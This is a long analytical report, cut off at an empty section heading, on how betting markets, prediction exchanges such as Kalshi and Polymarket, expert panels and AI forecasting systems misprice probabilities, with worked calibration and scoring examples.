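This late money appears to shrink the favorite-longshot bias. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* tracked the odds minute by minute in 30,631 American races between 2016 and 2018. Until a few minutes before the start, the public's odds stayed close to the morning line, which was badly biased. Horses listed at 1/1 won nearly two-thirds of the time rather than half, and those listed at 30/1 won about 1% of the time rather than 3%. The odds then shortened on favorites and lengthened on longshots, as expected if informed bettors were correcting the error.

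The timing does not prove that computers were responsible. Asch, Malkiel and Quandt had found in 1982, before computer teams were common, that late money moved the odds closer to the horses' true chances. The size of the bias also differs between tracks, and *Parallax and Tax* found none at some. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* attributes those differences to how honestly each track sets its morning line.

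A large bias remained in the final odds. Bets at 1/1 returned 85 cents on the dollar and bets at 30/1 returned 63 cents. Gramm and McKinney say that computer teams often get half the takeout back. With a 17% takeout, this rebate would raise the return on an average 1/1 favorite to only about 93 cents, so the teams have no reason to keep betting until the bias is gone.

Late betting also makes it harder to test a new model fairly. Benter could estimate the final odds before he bet because pools of more than $10 million per race kept them fairly stable. In New York's exacta pool, almost half the money now arrives in the last cycle. A historical test that uses the final odds gives the model information that a person betting a minute earlier would not have had, so the simulated profits may be impossible to collect.

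## Do Kalshi and Polymarket prices err in a regular way?

Researchers have found overpriced longshots on both Kalshi and Polymarket, even though traders there, unlike racetrack bettors, can see the current price and buy "No" as easily as "Yes", and Kalshi's standard fee is less than two cents per contract. The errors are often only a cent or two, and their size and even their direction depend on the market's subject, the time left until it resolves and how the errors are averaged.

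### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

For *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts, from the exchange's launch in 2021 to April 2025. They took each contract's last price before closing and, where possible, its price at the same time on each of the ten days before. Counting both the "Yes" and the "No" side gave them 313,972 prices. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and markets open for less than a day.

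Prices became more accurate as closing approached, but cheap contracts remained poor value. People who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while people who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. A straight line fitted to the "Yes" contracts gives the average profit in cents:

profit = −1.74 + 0.034 × price

At 10 cents, the line implies a loss of 1.4 cents and a payout rate of about 8.6%. At 90 cents, it implies a gain of 1.3 cents and a payout rate of 91.3%. Treating these prices as probabilities therefore gives an error of little more than a percentage point. At 2 cents, however, the line implies a loss of 1.7 cents, which is most of the price.

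The average contract lost 20% before fees. This is possible even though one trader's gain is another's loss, because the average gives every contract equal weight, whatever it cost. If a 5-cent "Yes" contract pays out 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% on average, while buyers of the matching 95-cent "No" contract gain 2.1%. The average of the two returns is about −19%, although no money has left the market.

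Heavier trading did not remove the bias. When Bürgi and colleagues split the contracts into five groups by volume, the line's slope was 0.045 in the least traded group and between 0.032 and 0.039 in the others.

### Why takers lose more than makers

Every Kalshi trade has a maker, whose offer is already on the exchange, and a taker, who accepts it. Six days before the US inflation figure for April 2025 came out, a trader could buy "Yes" on inflation above 0.3% immediately as a taker for 32 cents, or match the best bid of 28 cents as a maker and hope that someone would accept. Kalshi's website showed 28%, the price of the last trade.

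Takers lost 31.5% on average after fees, and makers lost 9.6%. Takers bought more of the cheapest contracts, but makers also lost money on those. On contracts costing 50 cents or more, makers earned 2.6%.

During these years only takers paid a fee, which was 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract at price P. The fee on 100 contracts is 34 cents whether the price is 5 cents or 95 cents, but that is about 7% of the $5 stake in the first case and only 0.4% of the $95 stake in the second. Fees therefore take a larger share of the stake from buyers of cheap contracts, but they are far too small to explain a 60% loss.

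In the model that Bürgi and colleagues propose, traders' beliefs determine whether they take an existing offer or make their own. If an offer on the inflation contract has a 60% chance of finding a taker, as in their main calculation, a trader who puts the chance of "Yes" at q percent expects to make q − 33.5 cents by paying 32 cents plus the fee, or 0.6 × (q − 28) cents by offering 28 cents. Taking is better only if q is above about 42. Someone who believes 35% will wait for the lower price, while someone who believes 50% won't risk missing the trade. Takers therefore have more extreme beliefs, which tend to be further from the truth.

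Disagreement alone can't reproduce the data, because makers would then earn their highest returns on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues also had to assume that traders judge all probabilities to be closer to 50% than they are. In their preferred version of the model, traders believe on average that an event with a true chance of 5% has a 9% chance.

The support for this account is indirect. An earlier version of the paper, *Makers and Takers* (2025), matched nearly the same returns with a different model, in which makers aim for a 4% return but overestimate their chance of winning by half a percentage point. Both models require some over-optimism, but return data alone aren't enough to identify where it comes from.

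### How the same Polymarket trades give three answers

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts, made between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it to the end, leaving out fees. The first section mentioned that their result for cheap contracts changes sign with the way purchases are grouped. Here are all three of their averages:

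| What gets equal weight | Return below 10 cents | 95% interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.8% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.3% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.4% |

For example, suppose that 100 elections have eight longshot candidates each, and 200 other events have one longshot contract each. On average, longshots lose 20% in the elections and gain 25% in the other events. Traders put 90% of their longshot money into the elections.

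- By dollar: 0.9 × (−20%) + 0.1 × 25% = −15.5%
- By contract: (800 × (−20%) + 200 × 25%) / 1,000 = −11%
- By event: (100 × (−20%) + 200 × 25%) / 300 = +10%

Polymarket's events differ in the same two ways. Events with many contracts had worse longshot returns, so weighting events equally, instead of contracts, raised the average return by 10.3 percentage points. Events that attracted more longshot money also had worse returns, so weighting events by spending lowered the average by 23.4 points. The spending-weighted average is the most uncertain of the three, although it covers about 100 million purchases, because a few heavily traded events can dominate it and all purchases of a contract win or lose together.

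The dollar average measures what the crowd as a whole lost. The contract average is more relevant to a forecaster pricing a contract picked at random. The event average matters to anyone who builds a test by drawing one question from each event, because such a test might show no overpricing of longshots.

A forecaster who relies on returns can also get the direction of the error wrong. With contracts weighted equally, cheap purchases lost 6.3% but paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, so lowering every price below 10 cents by the same amount would have made those forecasts worse on average. To see how both can be true, suppose half the contracts cost 2 cents and pay out 1% of the time, while the other half cost 9 cents and pay out 11% of the time. Buyers lose 50% on the first group and gain 22% on the second, for an average return of −14%, but the average payout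 rate is half a percentage point above the average price.

The losses also took time to appear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe followed $65 million of cheap contracts that makers bought. Judging by later trades, the contracts had gained 5% after five minutes and 7% after a day, but by the end they had lost 36%. The early gains may be partly an illusion, because the buyers could not necessarily have sold at those prices. Still, an AI forecaster trained to predict tomorrow's price would have had little chance to learn about this error.

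### Politics, crypto and sports

The averages for the whole exchange combine subjects with quite different errors. These are the returns on purchases below 10 cents, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Subject | Equal weight per contract | Equal weight per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% (−23.3 to −9.4) | −46.2% (−68.3 to −24.0) |
| Crypto | −14.8% (−17.8 to −11.9) | −12.6% (−19.8 to −5.4) |
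| Sports | +2.4% (−0.9 to +5.8) | +18.1% (−74.7 to +110.9) |

Politics and crypto show the usual favorite-longshot bias whether contracts are weighted equally or by dollars, and their favorites earned small profits. Sports longshots show no clear loss, and sports favorites lost 0.2% with contracts weighted equally. Sports supplied just over half of the contracts with low-priced purchases, so the exchange-wide figure doesn't reliably describe politics. Weather longshots lost 25% with contracts weighted equally but gained 25% when weighted by dollars, so the weighting can change the result within a subject too.

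However, sports may not be free of bias at every price. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis, used daily prices of 188,509 Polymarket contracts instead of individual purchases and found prices too close to 50% in every subject.

As on Kalshi, heavy trading did not eliminate longshot losses on Polymarket. The most heavily traded quarter of the longshot data had the largest loss, 28.7% per dollar, compared with 4% to 7% in the other three quarters. Takers also lost more than makers when buying cheap contracts. With contracts weighted equally, takers lost 31.2% and makers lost 3.5%, but when weighted by dollars, the losses were closer, at 22.2% and 17.6%.

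### What a 70-cent price means

Le measured calibration on both exchanges with the log-odds formula from the first section, using 353 million trades made up to December 2025. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

| Subject | 3–6 hours left | 1–2 days | 2–7 days | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
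| Politics | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

If the formula's constant is zero, a 70-cent political contract with a few days left has about an 83% chance of paying out, while a 70-cent weather contract with a few hours left has a 65% chance. Prices are generally closer to 50% when the result is more than a month away. This may be partly because buyers want compensation for waiting.

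Le could compare politics, sports and crypto across the two exchanges. Political prices were too close to 50% on Polymarket as well, with an average slope of 1.45, while the slopes for sports and crypto were both near 1.06. The effect of trade size did not replicate as well. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. This is surprising because economists usually expect large trades to carry more information. Polymarket showed a smaller gap in the same direction, but it was indistinguishable from zero once Le allowed for trades in the same market sharing an outcome. Typical political trades were about the same size on both exchanges, so bigger bets on Kalshi can't explain the difference between them.

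The table is less precise than it looks. A model using subject, time left and trade size accounts for 87% of the variation in Le's slopes, but roughly half of that variation is estimation noise. Le also found that the model predicted slopes poorly for a subject it had not been fitted to, so a slope for politics may not help with, say, scientific discoveries.

Even for politics, the two Kalshi studies differ on the size of the error. Bürgi and colleagues' fit for political contracts implies that a 70-cent "Yes" pays out just under 70% of the time, compared with Le's 83%. They used one price per contract per day from the last ten days before closing. Le's table gives larger trades more weight, and the largest 0.15% of trades made up about 15% of Kalshi's volume. Counting every trade equally lowers Le's political slope at two to seven days by 0.54, to about 1.3, and the corrected probability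 from 83% to 75%. Much of the apparent error therefore comes from a small number of very large trades. Kalshi's political data also cover only about 850 events, so a few surprising results could change any of these figures.

### Overconfident weather traders

Weather contracts can show the reverse of the favorite-longshot bias. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) covers contracts on daily high temperatures in ten cities between December 2025 and July 2026. Each of its 2,189 events divides the possible temperatures into about seven to eleven ranges, with one contract per range.

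Two days before the hottest part of the day, contracts below 10 cents were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points. That error faded as the day approached, but six hours before the peak, contracts between 75 and 95 cents paid out about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Traders seem to have become too sure of the leading temperature range while a neighboring one could still win. Le's slopes below 1 for short-term weather contracts on Kalshi also suggest overconfidence.

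Anyone who corrected these favorites with a formula for the usual bias would have raised prices that were already too high.

### The final minutes of a game

Sports prices also become less well calibrated near the end of a game. Moshrefi used 23 million Kalshi trades on professional basketball, baseball and hockey games from March to May 2026. Prices matched results closely when between half an hour and four hours remained. In the last ten minutes, the log-odds slope rose to 1.6 in basketball, 2.1 in baseball and 4.6 in hockey, and hockey contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out. Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions pay too much to insure themselves against the loss.

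Another possible cause is how Moshrefi sorted the trades. He measured time backward from the end of trading, which coincides with the end of the game, but people watching a game don't know when it will end. Baseball has no clock, and a tied hockey game goes to overtime. If a trailing hockey team ties the game in the last minute, the minutes before the goal may fall outside the final ten. The sorting therefore removes some comebacks from the final-ten-minute group, which makes cheap contracts look worse than they were. A live forecaster couldn't apply the correction without knowing when the game would end.

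### Parlays

A parlay is a single contract that pays only if several events, called legs, all happen. If the legs are independent, its fair price is the product of their probabilities, so a parlay of three 50-cent legs should cost 12.5 cents. Moshrefi compared the prices of 12,639 Kalshi parlays with the prices of their legs at almost the same moment. The legs of each parlay were on different games, and their prices came from the period when sports prices are well calibrated.

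The typical parlay with two to four legs cost almost exactly the product of its leg prices. With eight legs, it cost 7% too much, and with ten legs, 22% too much. This comparison doesn't depend on who won, so a run of unusual results can't have caused the overpricing. The figures for ten or more legs are rough because there were few such parlays.

Moshrefi also found that parlays paid out too rarely, with those priced at 30 cents winning about 24% of the time. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for a markup on longer parlays, because the data cover just 15 days of games and many parlays may have shared the same losing teams. The markup probably doesn't explain the shortfall either, since most parlays at such prices probably have only a few legs, and short parlays had no markup over their legs. An AI forecaster can avoid the markup without any forecasting skill by multiplying the leg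 prices instead of using the parlay's price.

### Does a correction survive fees?

*The Price is (Almost) Right* reports an overall slope of 1.11 for Polymarket. With this slope and a constant of zero, the recalibration formula multiplies the log-odds of every price by 1.11. A price of 10 cents has log-odds of −2.197, which become −2.439, or a probability of 8.0%. By symmetry, 90 cents becomes 92.0%, and 50 cents stays at 50%.

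Someone who trusts the corrected probability would buy "No" on cheap contracts. The table gives the expected profit per contract after the taker fee that Kalshi charged in the study by Bürgi and colleagues. The slope comes from a different exchange, but their Kalshi line implied a similar correction at 10 cents.

| Price of "Yes" | Corrected probability | Gain on "No" before fee | Fee | Gain after fee |
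|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5¢ | 3.7% | 1.33¢ | 0.33¢ | 1.00¢ |
| 10¢ | 8.0% | 1.97¢ | 0.63¢ | 1.34¢ |
| 20¢ | 17.7% | 2.33¢ | 1.12¢ | 1.21¢ |
| 30¢ | 28.1% | 1.92¢ | 1.47¢ | 0.45¢ |
| 40¢ | 38.9% | 1.07¢ | 1.68¢ | −0.61¢ |

The correction is larger than the fee for cheap contracts, but the table assumes that "Yes" and "No" together cost exactly a dollar. In the inflation market, "Yes" cost 32 cents and "No" cost 72. The midpoint for "Yes" was 30 cents, which the formula corrects to 28.1%, so "No" was worth 71.9 cents. Someone who bought "No" at 72 cents would have lost 0.1 cents on average, even before the fee.

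Makers avoid that cost, but they can't be sure of finding a taker, and Kalshi began charging them fees after April 2025. Their profit on contracts priced at 50 cents or more averaged 2.6%, with a standard deviation of 33%. With that much variation, it takes about 640 independent purchases for a 2.6% average to be two standard errors above zero.

This formula offers little to a forecaster who doesn't trade. It never moves a price by more than about 2.3 percentage points, so even if it is exactly right, it improves the expected Brier score by less than 0.0006. Le's slope of 1.83 for politics, if correct, would improve the expected score of a 70-cent contract by about 0.016. The possible gain is therefore largest in politics, where the two Kalshi studies disagree most about the slope.

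### Does it hold in later data?

A correction has to work on contracts that resolve after it is fitted, and few studies have checked this. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible curve to weather contract prices up to May 2026 and tested it on prices from July. None of their three accuracy scores improved significantly, because the error was concentrated in a small group of expensive contracts.

They also tested a simple betting rule on the July data, buying "No" on favorites priced between 75 and 95 cents in the last twelve hours. The rule returned 51% after fees on 184 trades, but only about 38 of them won, and the 95% interval for the return runs from roughly 2% to 103%. The calculation used average trade prices, which a real buyer might not have been able to get. Buying "No" on longshots one to two days ahead won 97.8% of the time but lost 0.2% after fees.

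*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports a similar test on online markets about whether people would achieve their own goals. With prices from one day after each market opened, a recalibration fitted to markets from before 2025 lowered the Brier score of later markets by 2.5%. In the study's main comparison, the improvement was 1.5% and could have been due to chance.

Small samples can also make accurate prices look strongly biased. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a forecasting system whose developers had results for 178 Polymarket contracts, sorted into ten price bands. Contracts at 20 to 30 cents paid out 12% of the time instead of 25%, but that band had only 33 contracts and was the worst of the ten. Even if every band were perfectly priced, at least one would fall that far short about a third of the time.

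On Kalshi, the slope of the line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in early 2025, a drop of about two standard errors. The slope was almost as low in 2022, so the decline may not last. Their results are now public, and mispricing in other financial markets has often shrunk after researchers described it. If traders respond the same way here, a formula fitted to the 2021–2025 prices will overcorrect later ones.

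## What errors do forecasting crowds make when no money is at stake?

Forecasters on sites such as Metaculus don't place bets, so they pay no fees and can't get the enjoyment of holding a longshot bet. But they also can't make money by correcting the crowd, and the site calculates the published forecast with a formula, usually a mean or a median, instead of deriving it from trades. Some of the crowd's errors come from that formula, and others come from the forecasters, who may copy each other or share the same bias.

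### Why averages sit too close to 50%

Suppose two forecasters start from even odds that a bill will pass. Each then learns something the other doesn't know, and each says 70%. In odds, 70% is 7 to 3, so each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3. Someone who had both pieces would multiply twice:

7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of about 84%

The average of the two forecasts is still 70%. Neither forecaster made a mistake, but neither knew that a second reason existed. If both had instead read the same poll, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 70% would be right. The gap grows quickly with the size of the crowd:

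| Forecasters who all say 70% | Average | Supported if the evidence is the same | Supported if the evidence is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 93% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% | 99% |

The usual correction, called extremizing, takes the forecasters' average log-odds and multiplies it by a factor a:

log-odds of the corrected forecast = a × average log-odds

For the two forecasters above, the right factor is 2 if their evidence is independent and 1 if it is the same. If half of each forecaster's evidence is shared, the factor is 1.5 and the combined forecast is 78%. Staying at 70% when the evidence supports 84% adds about 0.021 to the expected Brier score, the same amount as moving to 84% when the evidence supports 70%.

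In 2014, the psychologist Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for making pooled forecasts more extreme. Individual forecasters lack some of the relevant evidence, and they also make random errors, which pull the average toward 50%. If the best estimate is 95%, a forecaster can be at most five points too high but can easily be fifteen points too low. Three people who say 99%, 95% and 79% average 91%, although the first and last misjudge the odds by about the same factor. Their median is 95%. Metaculus's median therefore avoids the pull from random errors, but it does not correct for evidence being spread among many people.

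Pushing away from 50% also assumes that the forecasters started there. Suppose events of some kind happen 10% of the time, and two forecasters with independent evidence each say 30%. Their combined evidence supports about 62%, but doubling the log-odds of 30% moves the forecast in the wrong direction, to 16%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) more precisely describes the correction as a push away from the prior probability, which is the one people would give before seeing any particular evidence.

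### Does the correction work on real forecasts?

Nobody can directly observe how much evidence forecasters share, so researchers choose the factor that best fits past outcomes. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived a formula of this type from a model of how experts estimate probabilities and applied it to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. On those geopolitical questions, moving the average forecast further from 50% made it more accurate. The formula has only one number to fit, which the paper presents as protection against overfitting, or tuning a formula to accidents in old data.

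Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. They attribute the team's success to five things: finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams, grouping the best into elite teams, and using new methods of combining forecasts. The list doesn't measure how much the correction contributed by itself.

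*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* describes a later test on Metaculus questions that also favored extremizing, but cautions that whoever applies the correction has to pick the factor. Overfitting is probably a small danger with one factor and many questions. A larger danger is that a factor fitted to one crowd may not suit another. Metaculus forecasts had tended to be too close to 50%, so almost any modest push away from 50% would have looked good on the old questions. Metaculus users can also see each other's forecasts, which changes how much evidence they share.

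Suppose the two forecasters at 70% compare notes, reason well, and both move to 84%. Someone who assumes their forecasts are independent and doubles the log-odds will then publish 97%, which is too high. But if the forecasters see each other's number and stay at 70% because the agreement reassures them, doubling the log-odds still gives the right answer, 84%. The published forecasts alone can't show how much the forecasters have already adjusted for each other's evidence.

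### Seeing other people's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people see each other's estimates. The researchers put 144 Zurich students into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and received small payments for answers near the truth. The students learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's average after each round on another two, and saw everybody's answers on the last two.

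When students could see one another's estimates, the estimates converged and the students became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The correct answer also lay closer to the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues measured this with a score that is 6 when half of the 12 estimates lie on each side of the truth and 0 when all of them lie on the same side. Seeing others' estimates lowered the score by about one point.

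Their analysis rests on an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. If the truth is 70 and two people guess 60 and 90, their average is 75 and the collective error is 25. Their individual squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250, and subtracting the diversity of 225 gives the same 25. If both people now move to 75, the collective error is still 25, but the diversity is zero. An observer who sees only the matching guesses no longer has the spread between them as a sign that 75 might be wrong.

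But the average individual error has also fallen, from 250 to 25. For the students too, if diversity shrinks while the collective error stays the same, they must have become more accurate on average. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agreement misleads onlookers than that talking makes people worse forecasters.

The study's footnotes weaken it further. The collective error fell slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the average, but that may be an accident of the questions. A few enormous guesses inflated the averages. For Switzerland's population density, the mean of all first estimates was 2,644 people per square kilometer, while the true figure was 184. Most students had guessed too low, so a misleadingly high average pulled them toward the truth. The groups also seem to have differed from the start, since first estimates were more diverse when students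 knew nobody would see them.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) challenges the general conclusion. Its simple mathematical model, in which estimates drift at random and attract each other, reproduces the earlier results, but influence in the model can help or harm depending on how accurate and diverse the crowd was initially. The students also exchanged only numbers, whereas Good Judgment's teams could exchange evidence and arguments, and Mellers and colleagues credit teamwork with improving forecasts.

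### A panel that expects the worst

If all forecasters share an error, neither working independently nor working in teams will remove it. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, regularly asks hundreds of colleagues for the probability of events such as political violence after an election. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked these surveys' forecasts of 69 harmful events, with an average of 254 forecasts per event. The experts' average forecast was about 45%, but only 22% of the events happened. In the October 2024 survey, the figures were 44% and 11%. Even specialists in American politics, the least pessimistic group, overstated the risks by almost 20 percentage points.

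The panel's median forecasts went wrong in an uneven way. The middle row of this table follows from the overall rate of 22%:

| Median forecast | Events | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 13 | about 1 |
| Above 75% | 16 | 13 |

Extremizing would be the wrong remedy here because it would leave a median of 50% unchanged and raise one of 70%, although events with medians in that range hardly ever happened. Little instead fitted a generalized additive model, a smooth curve that takes its shape from the data, to past medians and outcomes. A logit link, the same log-odds scale as before, keeps its estimates between 0 and 100%. For forecasts made in November 2024, the curve lowered the estimated chance that Trump would create a board to review generals from 70% to 41%, and the chance that the Senate parliamentarian would be removed by June 2025 from 50% to 14%. It left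 the highest forecasts nearly unchanged.

| Mean squared error | Raw | Corrected for pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median of all experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The raw median forecast of hundreds of political scientists scored 0.17, no better than giving every event a 22% chance, the rate at which such events happen. The corrected median scored 0.10, so the experts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones but assigned them inaccurate probabilities.

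The curve may improve forecasts of new events less, since Little appears to have scored it on the same 69 events used to fit it. It also makes its largest changes between 50% and 75%, where it is based on only about 13 events, and many of the outcomes depended on the same few elections. Two later outcomes fit the curve: the parliamentarian kept her job, and Trump directed the Justice Department to drop January 6 cases, which the experts had thought very likely. "Pessimism" may be the wrong name for the error, because the surveys included too few neutral events to show whether experts exaggerate the chance of bad news in particular or of dramatic events in general.

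### AI forecasts of the same events

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) applied the same type of correction to a July 2026 survey of 568 experts. It compared the results with forecasts from the Metaculus community and three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, all of which had ranked among the top ten in Metaculus tournaments with hundreds of entrants. The dates differed, which gives the later forecasts an advantage. Mantic's forecasts date from June 16 and the Metaculus figures from August 11, according to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026).

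The experts answered six of the questions. Forecasts from all sources were low for a suspension of habeas corpus in 2027–2028 (4% to 11%) and fairly close on whether the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure in those years (46% to 61%). They differed more on whether two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. The corrected expert forecast was 14% and the Metaculus forecast was 17%, compared with 26% from Preseen, 37% from FutureSearch and 42% from Mantic.

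The news since the November election has not clearly favored either side. Doug Jones declined to concede the Alabama governor's race on election night (Everett, 2026, *Doug Jones refuses to concede governor's election to Tommy Tuberville*), but that refusal may not be final, and the question counts only competitive races. In Alaska, Senator Dan Sullivan waited three weeks and then accepted the certified result (Hanson, 2026, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*). If the answer is no, the experts' 14% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.02 and FutureSearch's 37% forecast a score of 0.14. That would be weak evidence against FutureSearch, since a 37% forecast already implies that "no" is more likely.

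Other questions do have outcomes. Bright Line Watch compared the AI forecasts with Metaculus on 26 questions about 2025–2026 that were still open, and the largest disagreements were about whether something had already happened:

| Event in 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader joins a campaign or takes a civilian executive post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Yes |
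| Agency gives a firm a $100 million benefit after $1 million in spending linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Yes |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Open |
| Justice Department announces a case against a leading opposition figure | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Open |
| Administration alters or delays a major economic statistic | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Open |
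| Official directs law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Open |

Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, filed to run for Congress on January 20, less than six months after leaving active duty, which met the terms of the first question. The crowd's forecast was still 7% when Metaculus resolved the question, after Preseen and FutureSearch had pointed to her candidacy. On the second question, FutureSearch identified a Homeland Security contract that qualified. In both cases, the systems succeeded by checking public facts against the exact terms of the question, which most of the crowd had evidently not done, rather than by predicting the future.

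A real-money market might have corrected this error sooner. On an exchange, anyone who noticed Lacore's filing could have bought "Yes" at 7 cents and collected a dollar. On Metaculus, that person could improve their score and perhaps win part of a $10,000 prize pool shared across the whole tournament.

The AI systems were also too quick to decide that events had happened. At least one system relied heavily on past evidence for each of seven questions, six of which are in the table. Two of those six resolved as "yes" on that evidence. Bright Line Watch judged the evidence insufficient for the other four, any of which could still resolve as "yes" by the end of December. Preseen and FutureSearch cited past mergers that seemed to settle the seventh question, but Metaculus annulled it because its terms were faulty.

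The AI median and Metaculus agreed much more closely on questions about 2027–2028, when none of the events can have happened yet. Their correlation was 0.88 across 38 questions, compared with 0.30 for 2025–2026. Agreement was easy on many of these questions because the events had just occurred and seemed likely to recur. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.65. Sizable differences remained. For example, Metaculus gave a 45% chance that an official would direct law enforcement not to enforce a court order, while the three AI forecasts ranged from 11% to 17%.

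## Do AI forecasters score better than the price or crowd they are compared with?

Bright Line Watch compared AI and Metaculus forecasts on a few dozen questions, most of which had no outcome yet. Other researchers have scored AI forecasters on hundreds or thousands of events with known outcomes. In these tests, most AI forecasters did worse than the market price. The best systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters, and a few recent models have beaten Kalshi and Polymarket prices by small margins.

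### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the live test from the first section, in rounds of 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data such as stock prices, economic statistics and conflict records. The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Metaculus, the play-money exchange Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Only the market questions come with a market price or crowd forecast that an AI forecaster could beat.

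Forecasters see each market question with its shown price (ForecastBench's "freeze value"), which is the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before forecasts are due. The scoring uses a newer price, from the due date. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the institute does this because entrants can use search tools and so aren't limited to ten-day-old information.

The score gap is the price's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so a positive gap means the forecaster did better. Suppose the price on the due date is 30% and an AI forecasts 40%. If the event happens, the gap is 0.7² − 0.6² = +0.13. If it doesn't, the gap is 0.3² − 0.4² = −0.07. The AI scores better on average if the true chance is above 35%, halfway between the price and the forecast.

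ForecastBench also uses the gap to compare people with AI systems, because the two groups answered different questions. On market questions, it treats two forecasters as equally good if they beat the price by the same margin.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reviews the reasoning and gives a final probability.

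"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to show a difference, but a system slightly worse than the superforecasters could easily produce the same values. The institute wrote that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

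Still, progress was faster than expected. In January, the superforecasters had led by 0.017 in Brier score across both kinds of question. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) extrapolated the trend and estimated that AI would match them in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024. In that exercise, superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. They normally work in teams, which the Good Judgment Project found to help, and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The company also argues that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are data questions that favor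 AI. This objection matters less when AI is compared with market prices than with human forecasters, since such questions have a price too.

Age alone doesn't make the human forecasts a bad benchmark. Thirty-nine superforecasters made them on one day, and their score gap on the 57 market questions that have since resolved is +0.0173. That gap is still valid for those questions, but prices in 2024 may have been easier to beat than prices in 2026. If so, achieving the same gap would take more skill today. Dominus adjusted for one difference between the two sets of questions, how close the prices were to 0 or 100%, and the superforecasters' result barely changed. This adjustment can't show whether a 30% price in 2024 was as accurate as a 30% price in 2026.

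The small sample is at least as serious a problem. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' gap runs from +0.0016 to +0.0354, so the score that the AI systems have matched is itself quite uncertain. There are also many AI entries, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster's warning that one of them would eventually pass the human score by luck. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

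### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

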